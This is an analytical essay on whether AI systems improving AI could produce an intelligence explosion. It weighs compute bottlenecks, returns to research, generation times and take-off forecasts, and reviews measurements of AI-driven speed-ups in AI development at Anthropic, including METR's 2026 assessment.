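Researchers test ideas about AI by training models. A company can run a million automated researchers on its existing chips, but it can't also give each of them a large experiment. If research needs experiments in proportion to ideas, most of the extra researchers will have to wait to test theirs.

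Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into the standard model by replacing labor with a mixture of labor and research compute. What matters is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In the terms used above, their conditions for explosive growth are:

- If σ is above one, labor can stand in for compute, and the condition is still λ/β > 1.
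- If σ is exactly one, the condition is (1 − γ) × λ/β > 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research.
- If σ is below one, β has to be negative, which means that ideas would have to get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. The more companies increased compute per employee in response, the higher σ should be. This method gave 2.58, so labor and compute looked like good substitutes. But the largest models also grew, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative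 in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Either answer rests on 27 observations. The weakest data are for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant over time, and they say it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but the disagreement suggests that nobody outside the companies knows how the ratio has changed.

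Ho and Whitfill consider the middle case, where σ is one. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024 and $1 billion on research compute, which makes compute 59% of the total. Adjusting for equity and for staff who don't do research raises this to about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill settle on two-thirds. If compute stays fixed, r must be multiplied by one-third. Even the estimate of 1.9 for language models then falls to about 0.6, which is too low for the loop to accelerate.

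**How high is the ceiling?** A bottleneck can still leave room for a large speed-up first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, and no faster. If labor and compute start out equally important, the ceiling is

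2^(σ/(1 − σ))

which is 32 in this case. It would be 512 if σ were 0.9 and only 2 if σ were 0.5. Progress 30 times as fast would fit two and a half years' work into a month, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.5 matters far more in practice than whether σ is slightly above or below one. The ratio of labor to compute has also changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI without either becoming a hard limit. That is some evidence against a very low σ for raw compute, though it says less about near-frontier experiments.

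Better algorithms might also relieve the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency doubles both inputs, AI researchers and useful experiments, the condition goes back to λ/β > 1 whatever σ is. Whitfill and Wu reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train the largest models by the same proportion. A company that uses the saved compute to train a stronger model can then run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

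So the dispute is largely about how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. If researchers could rely on experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand with the compute that one takes now. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But each improvement in extrapolation speeds up research only once. To remove the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolation as the models grew.

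Some evidence suggests that small experiments fail to reveal many of the gains that methods bring at larger scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute and fairly small ones at low levels. If much of past progress was like this, estimates of r from a period of rapidly growing compute are too high for a loop with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues offer a plausible alternative explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large models because they expected to have more compute every year. An AI with fixed compute might look for different methods and find them.

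Ho and Whitfill would like to settle this by experiment, for example by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover. But they admit that testing whether a method works at the largest scale takes as much compute as training one of the largest models, which very few organizations can afford.

### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose an equation for how people, AI and compute combine. They go round the loop and ask how strongly each quantity responds to the one before. These responses are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in an output for a 1% change in an input, and multiplying them gives the strength of the loop. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

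(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Because the terms multiply, one weak link can stop the acceleration however strong the others are.

They set the return to research at one because efficiency and research inputs had each been tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI derives from benchmark results. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, an elasticity of 6.5 in their units. With a return of one, the loop sustains itself if each doubling of efficiency at least doubles research effort. For that to happen, each point on the index must raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

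The observed gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the total gain would have had to be more than ninefold.

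Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only the engineers' own work, which is one part of research. If labor makes up a third of research inputs and compute the rest, quadrupling labor's productivity raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3% per point.

The loop may be stronger than this. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. If efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, it rises above 40%. Research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported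 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

I think the calibration is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether an explosion has begun. If AI companies published how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, those figures would replace several of the calibration's guesses.

The loop needs only the abilities that help to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could keep getting better at optimizing training code, where a program can check the result, while improving much less at jobs where good data are scarce. AI research would then speed up while AI's effects elsewhere lagged.

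An acceleration could also stop early if AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step comes to need a million times less compute, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help more with methods that are cheap to test, such as ways of running a model faster, than with new network designs. In one experiment they cite, AI agents found cheap ways to speed up the training of a small model, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

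All these calculations hold compute fixed, but better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data. This second loop could help sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, though building chips and data centers takes much longer than copying software.

### Friction and the case for an explosion

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but expects friction to weaken the effect considerably. In a 2026 essay, he calls this "lossy self-improvement". An older Interconnects post, *State of play of AI progress*, predicted that AI would become about 95% reliable at many tasks it could then do only 1% to 5% of the time, while the constraints on software work would stay largely the same. Such gains are less impressive over a long project. An agent that gets each of 20 steps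 right 95% of the time completes all 20 without a mistake only 36% of the time, so someone or something still has to find and fix the errors.

In the standard model, friction prevents acceleration only if it gets worse as the AI workforce grows. If AI researchers always waste half their effort, the loop runs more slowly but accelerates under the same condition, because a constant loss doesn't change the exponents. But if a 1% gain in efficiency adds only f% to useful research labor, because more copies mean more coordination and more repeated work, the condition for acceleration becomes f × r > 1. If r is 1.4, progress slows down when f is below about 0.7. Lambert's conclusion is therefore compatible with the higher estimates of r, but it needs evidence that the losses grow with the workforce.

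Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Eth and Davidson, make the opposing case, starting with the size of the possible AI workforce. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a working day. At that rate, the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty. This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

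They argue that a larger workforce would matter because progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. That is likely true, but adding researchers may not speed up progress as much as removing them slows it. If labor and compute are equally important and σ is 0.5, cutting labor to a tenth would make research 5.5 times slower, while increasing labor tenfold would make research only 1.8 times faster.

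Their main evidence is Ho and Whitfill's estimates. From these, they calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. This result depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio, so it relies on the implausible λ of 1.40. With the same ratio but a λ of 0.6, the same calculation gives about three years, which is still very fast.

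Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on compute is mixed and that data could limit progress in fields such as biology, where AI can't quickly check its own answers. They also say that r must eventually fall below one as AI approaches physical limits. They conclude that an explosion is possible and serious enough to prepare for. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it doesn't justify confidence that r is above one once compute is fixed.

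### What carries over to a system that rewrites itself

Almost all of this evidence comes from organizations where many people develop new methods and train new models, so it applies most directly to a successor chain. Nobody has estimated r for a system that rewrites itself, and the returns could be quite different.

Diminishing returns affect both paths, so a program that rewrites itself has its own version of β. It also needs compute to run and to test each change. If it can do only some of the work, the remaining tasks will hold it back just as they would hold back a company's AI researchers.

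Duplicated effort is mainly a problem for a successor chain with thousands of copies working at once, though it also affects self-modifying systems that try many edits at the same time. A single system making one change at a time avoids duplication but loses the benefit of parallel work.

A successor chain needs the most training compute and data. A system that changes its own weights usually needs much less of both, and one that rewrites only its scaffold needs neither. If training compute turns out to be the tightest constraint, either kind of self-modifying system could keep improving when a company could not afford to train another model.

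However, the fixed model would still limit an agent that improves only its scaffold, as it did in the experiments with self-modifying agents. In Tadepalli's terms, a better scaffold may raise efficiency by doing the same work in fewer steps, but the returns on capability would eventually fall below one, and efficiency gains could not make up for that. A successor chain can raise both efficiency and capability if it has the compute to train the next model.

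## How fast could each path go?

How long a take-off lasts depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long each round takes. The returns parameter r covers the gains but not the time needed to turn a good idea into a working system. That time differs a lot between the two paths. An agent can edit its own scaffold in minutes, while a company needs months to train a new large model.

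### Solomonoff's speed explosion

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described a take-off driven by speed alone. At the time, the computing power that a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years. Suppose artificial computer scientists come to equal the whole human community in capacity. With twice the workforce, the next doubling takes two years. The same budget then buys more artificial scientists, and later doublings come sooner still. Solomonoff put this into two equations:

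dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the annual spending on artificial scientists, and A is 0.173, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1.

For any positive R, c goes to infinity at a definite date. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much capacity as the original community (R = 1), this takes less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes between 21 and 22 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

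Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down at some point, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in 11 years was very likely.

Ord gives a simpler version, in which the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research, but chip makers have needed more and more researchers and money to keep up the pace.

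It also assumes that only research takes time. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, with 18 months of design and six months of building. Faster thinking cuts the design work to nine months and then to four and a half, but the building still takes six months. After four years, the machines have completed two doublings instead of infinitely many, and the third is due six weeks later.

The speed explosion is a kind of successor chain, because the machines design new hardware and never alter themselves.

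### Why the length of a round matters

Solomonoff's equations and the standard economic model both treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately started helping with research. But an idea for better training doesn't help AI researchers until a model uses it. Ord therefore divides improvement into rounds and calls the length of a round the generation time.

He compares this with the feedback between a microphone and a speaker 30 meters away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel back to the microphone. Those steps are short enough to approximate with a continuous equation. The approximation is much less safe for AI, where a round can last for months.

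If every round takes the same time, capability can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gains are, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before that date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each six-month round squares it, to 4, 16, 256 and so on. After ten rounds, or five years, capability is a number with 309 digits, which is still finite. During the tenth round, it doubles every nine hours on average, though the round still takes six months.

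Reaching infinity in finite time is called a singularity. Ord's singularity theorem gives two conditions, both of which must hold:

1. Rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. This is the Zeno condition.
2. The gains add up without limit. This is the boundlessness condition.

In symbols, if Tₙ is the length of round n and ΔAₙ is its gain, the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … must be finite and the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … must be infinite.

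Rounds can keep getting shorter and still narrowly fail the Zeno condition. If they take one month, then half a month, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length eventually exceeds any limit. If the nth round instead takes 1/n² months, so that the second takes a quarter of a month and the third a ninth, all of them fit into about seven weeks. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this difference when he improved Solomonoff's model in the 1990s.

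Whether growth has a singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity in finite time, is a poor guide to how fast it would be in practice. Two of Ord's examples show this. In both, capability starts at 1 and the first round takes a month. In the explosive example, round n takes 1/n months and multiplies the capability level A by 2ᴬ. In the sluggish one, round n takes very slightly less time (1/n^1.01 months) and adds only 1/n to the level. After about two months, the explosive process has reached a number with 620 digits, while the sluggish one has reached about 3. Yet only the sluggish process has a singularity, after about 100 months. The explosive process is still far more worrying for anyone concerned about a fast take-off.

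Growth can also be faster than exponential without a singularity, if the growth rate keeps rising. Ord gives the example of monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If this pattern continued for a year, capability would be about 310 times its starting level, compared with about three times if growth stayed at 10%. Ord thinks a strong feedback loop is much more likely to produce this kind of growth than a singularity, because he doubts that rounds can shrink all the way to zero.

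A minimum length for each round limits how fast capability can grow. Suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes six months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The first four rounds finish after 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25 months, and infinitely many finish within 12. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The fourth round finishes after 11.5 months and the fifth after 12.5. Capability is therefore 16 times its starting level at the end of the year, and it doubles every month from then on.

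| Shortest possible round | Level after 12 months | Level after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | Infinite |
| One month | 16 | 65,536 |
| Three months | 8 | 128 |
| Six months | 4 | 16 |

Shortening the minimum from six months to one makes a fourfold difference after one year and a 4,096-fold difference after two.

### The loops open to each path

Ord mentions loops that take from seconds (redesigning a scaffold) to decades (developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips).

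| What improves | Time for one round | What stays the same | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold | Seconds to hours | The model | Single system |
| Existing weights, through fine-tuning | Hours to weeks | The network's size and structure | Either |
| The whole model, through a new training run | Months | The hardware | Successor chain |
| Chips, factories and data centers | Years | The basic chip technology, in most rounds | Either |

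The fastest self-improvement loops change the least about the system. Ord thinks it very unlikely that a fixed agent could keep improving without limit by redesigning its own scaffold, and the plateaus in scaffold experiments support his view. If each edit brings half the gain of the one before, faster editing only means the agent reaches its limit sooner.

Hardware is the slowest of the four loops. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the lead time. On recent trends, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Solomonoff's explosion depended on the hardware loop, but recent arguments for a fast take-off mostly rely on software, which can improve while the hardware stays the same.

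### Are generations getting shorter?

Companies are releasing models more often. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic between the start of 2026 and September 22, or one every 19 days. Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 days in the second. However, these figures combine several product lines. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 57 days later on July 24, and Opus 5.5 60 days after that on September 22, so releases within that line were not speeding up.

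The interval between releases can also be shorter than the generation time. A company that starts a new six-month project every month will eventually release a model every month, but a model that uses lessons from a finished model will still take at least six months to build. Several releases may share the same pretrained network and differ only in their post-training.

Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* checked for this by filling in scores between releases, and its main conclusions held up. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, which would be much more informative than release dates.

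Epoch AI found in 2025 that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected this growth to end around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months, because a company could do better than a longer run by starting later with improved chips and methods.

A short calculation shows where the nine months come from. A run that takes L years has to start L years before its deadline. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, starting that early makes each month of training less effective by a factor of e^(−gL). The total useful training is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when

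L = 1/g

Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. This makes g about 1.4 and L, the longest worthwhile training run, 8.6 months. If AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast, L would fall to about a month. Training runs are therefore long partly because of the current pace of progress, and companies would have good reason to shorten them if progress sped up.

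### Training time as a limit

Ord notes that Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep making their own training faster. This could satisfy the Zeno condition if it could continue indefinitely, but neither they nor Ord expects it to. Ord thinks training time would eventually reach a minimum.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates that retraining would delay the acceleration of AI progress by only about 20%. He starts from a rough estimate that, once AI does all the research, software has to double in quality about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. For overall AI progress to become twice as fast, training must also take half as long. The company can achieve this by using one more doubling in efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of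 a better model in the same time. The pace of AI progress then doubles after about six software doublings rather than five.

This assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as AI takes over more of the research. Retraining is a bigger obstacle if full automation arrives suddenly, while a training run still takes 100 days. Davidson simulated this sudden case with software progress already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how long capability takes to go to infinity in his simulations, though in practice it would reach some other limit sooner.

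| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or AI systems can improve a lot without retraining. His simulations don't set a minimum length for training, so they are more useful for estimating the early delay than for predicting when an explosion would end.

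Chan and colleagues consider training runs, which can take three months or more, the most significant of the slow steps in AI research, though they found no direct evidence of how much these would hold progress back. They estimate that progress could become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. At that rate, methods would double in efficiency roughly every two weeks, or about six times during a three-month run, leaving the new model badly out of date before it was finished. Companies would have to shorten their runs or keep improving existing models through post-training, and nobody knows how far either approach could go.

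Producing data could also slow each round. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI will have to produce its own data once it surpasses human experts, which will slow an explosion but not stop it.

### How much progress could fit into a year?

Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at roughly a steady rate.
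2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a plateau.

The third phase assumes that each round improves capability by a fixed percentage. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. The ceiling on capability might come from the available chips or training data, the limits of neural networks, or some weakness in the first system, so an explosion could stop well short of the greatest possible intelligence. Ord also warns that progress could be dangerously fast even if the curve kept its shape. For example, a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's progress every year.

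Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assign probabilities to different amounts of progress. They imagine a company that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute stays fixed. In their simulations, software progress is initially 2 to 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. The returns parameter, which has a median of 1.2, then determines whether the pace rises or falls. Software reaches its limits after as much further progress as 6 to 16 years would bring at recent rates.

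| Progress at recent rates | Probability of fitting into one year | Into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2. Davidson and Houlden think fitting 30 years of progress into one year would require a major change in how AI works.

The 60% figure depends heavily on the initial speed-up, which is largely a judgment based on surveys and rough calculations. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to additional compute. A year of software progress at eight times the usual pace would yield roughly four years of overall progress, even if the pace rose no further. Fitting ten years into one would require software progress to average 20 times the usual pace, so that result depends much more on the feedback loop.

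Including the need to retrain models barely changed the results. The probability of at least three years' progress in one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. But the version with retraining assumes that training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. At ten times the present pace, a three-month training run would have to take nine days. If companies couldn't shorten training that much, a successor chain would progress more slowly than the forecast implies.

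Other forecasts vary widely. Davidson and Houlden estimate, by a very rough conversion, that *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, has about ten years of progress in 13 months. They give about a 20% chance of faster progress. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue past a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Nick Bostrom thought in 2014 that a transition of days or weeks was plausible, and Yudkowsky in 2013 included "days or seconds" among the possibilities. A take-off that quick would have to rely on scaffold edits and brief fine-tuning, since no other software loop finishes in time.

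### Short rounds or large gains

Self-editing is much quicker per round, but a successor chain can still be very fast if each new model brings a large enough gain. Effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is a thousandfold increase and ten years is a ten-billion-fold one. The table shows how much each generation would have to contribute to fit either amount of progress into one year.

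| Time per generation | For 3 years' progress in one year | For 10 years' progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 5.6-fold | 316-fold |
| One month | 1.8-fold | 6.8-fold |

At the recent pace, effective compute grows about 1.8-fold every three months. A chain with three-month generations would need about three times that growth factor per generation to fit three years of progress into one year. That would be difficult, but it wouldn't require faster training. Fitting ten years of progress into one looks very hard unless generations get shorter.

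A company can also run the fast loops while the next model trains, so a successor chain can keep the speed of self-editing.

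## How much of AI development do AI systems already do?

Most forecasts of a fast take-off begin with a company whose AI systems can replace its researchers. No company has such systems yet, but AI systems already do much of the work that goes into new models. A successor chain could start gradually in this way, with people doing a smaller share of the work on each new generation.

Whether a chain of successors has started depends on which work the AI does. If a researcher thinks of an experiment and a model writes the code for it, the model is helping with a task. If the model also decides which experiments are worth running, trains a new model and judges whether it is an improvement, it is designing its successor. Help with tasks can make research much faster, but people still have to direct the research, and their time is limited.

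### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, so the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

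The company also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so this tests how well a model carries out research, not how well it chooses what to research.

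Claude had more freedom in a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers was closed by the strong model under weak supervision. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' result failed to transfer cleanly to full-size models, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to build a better full-size model.

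Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment too. It found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Models are improving at this task, but a score above 50% doesn't mean they have better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly.

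### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit, tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research as a whole. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The answer depends little on how easily code and other work substitute for each other. If they are poor substitutes, AI must have made coding far faster to produce an eightfold increase, and researchers have gained a lot of time for other work. If they are good substitutes, researchers have moved much of their time into coding, and AI's effect per hour is smaller.

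The estimate is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which reduces the gain to between 1.8-fold and 2.1-fold. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as elaborate tools for viewing a project's data. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5-fold, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

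AI speeds up research by less than it raises researchers' productivity, because research also needs compute. Kwa quotes a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, that the pace of research rises with the 0.55 power of labor. Under this rule, Kwa's 2.8-fold productivity gain would make research about 1.8 times as fast, and the more cautious 2.5-fold gain about 1.7 times as fast.

Self-reports give higher numbers. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that a straightforward reading of the claim has a strong implication: Anthropic would be indifferent between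 its present situation and having no AI but technical staff who all did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author considers this very unlikely.

Outside Anthropic, METR (2026) surveyed engineers and researchers about how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. Self-reports like these can be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but measuring the pace of model development directly would be much better than relying on self-reports.

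### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR made such a measurement in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave METR staff access to internal data from August 12 to October 29. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the work. The team could not try the unreleased models itself.

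The public measure of progress was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
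| Anthropic's models, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a year brings nearly two years' worth of the old progress. But the interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well.

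METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's staff use new models before the public does, and some models are never released. METR dated each model from when most employees could use it. Including the internal models also made it less likely that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, which someone who saw only the released models could reasonably have concluded.

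METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its subjective guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on what caused the speed-up, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more.

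Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, and Anthropic wanted to avoid sharing information that could speed up other developers. Partway through the assessment, the company also dropped a planned check on how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

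Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two. The private version had a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

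A doubled pace is good evidence that AI is helping to build better AI, but weaker evidence of a loop that sustains its own acceleration. Progress could stay at twice its old speed for years, and one year of steeper growth in an index isn't enough to tell whether it will keep accelerating. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's view that AI can't yet make major contributions to the central parts of training without human help. Staff did describe "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

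### Cotra's tenfold estimate

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a figure of about ten in four steps:

1. Overall progress is twice as fast as it was.
2. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better methods have to account for the whole increase. Progress in methods must therefore be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubts about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
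3. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If they are equally important and only labor has sped up, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress uses up easy discoveries faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. That brings the figure to perhaps ten.

The second step depends on how much of past progress came from better methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If methods supplied a share s of past growth and overall progress is now a times as fast, methods must be improving

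1 + (a − 1)/s

times as fast. With a at 2, this is 3 if methods supplied half of past growth and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds.

New evidence suggests that algorithmic progress accounts for a larger share of capability growth. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (December 2026) wrote that it had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan has seen the figures that outsiders have to guess. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time. Public estimates of its training compute have usually been too high. The table applies Cotra's third step to two possible shares. Four-fifths is an illustration of what "dominated" might mean, not Kaplan's number.

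| Overall pace compared with before | Labor speed-up if methods supplied half of past growth | If methods supplied four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
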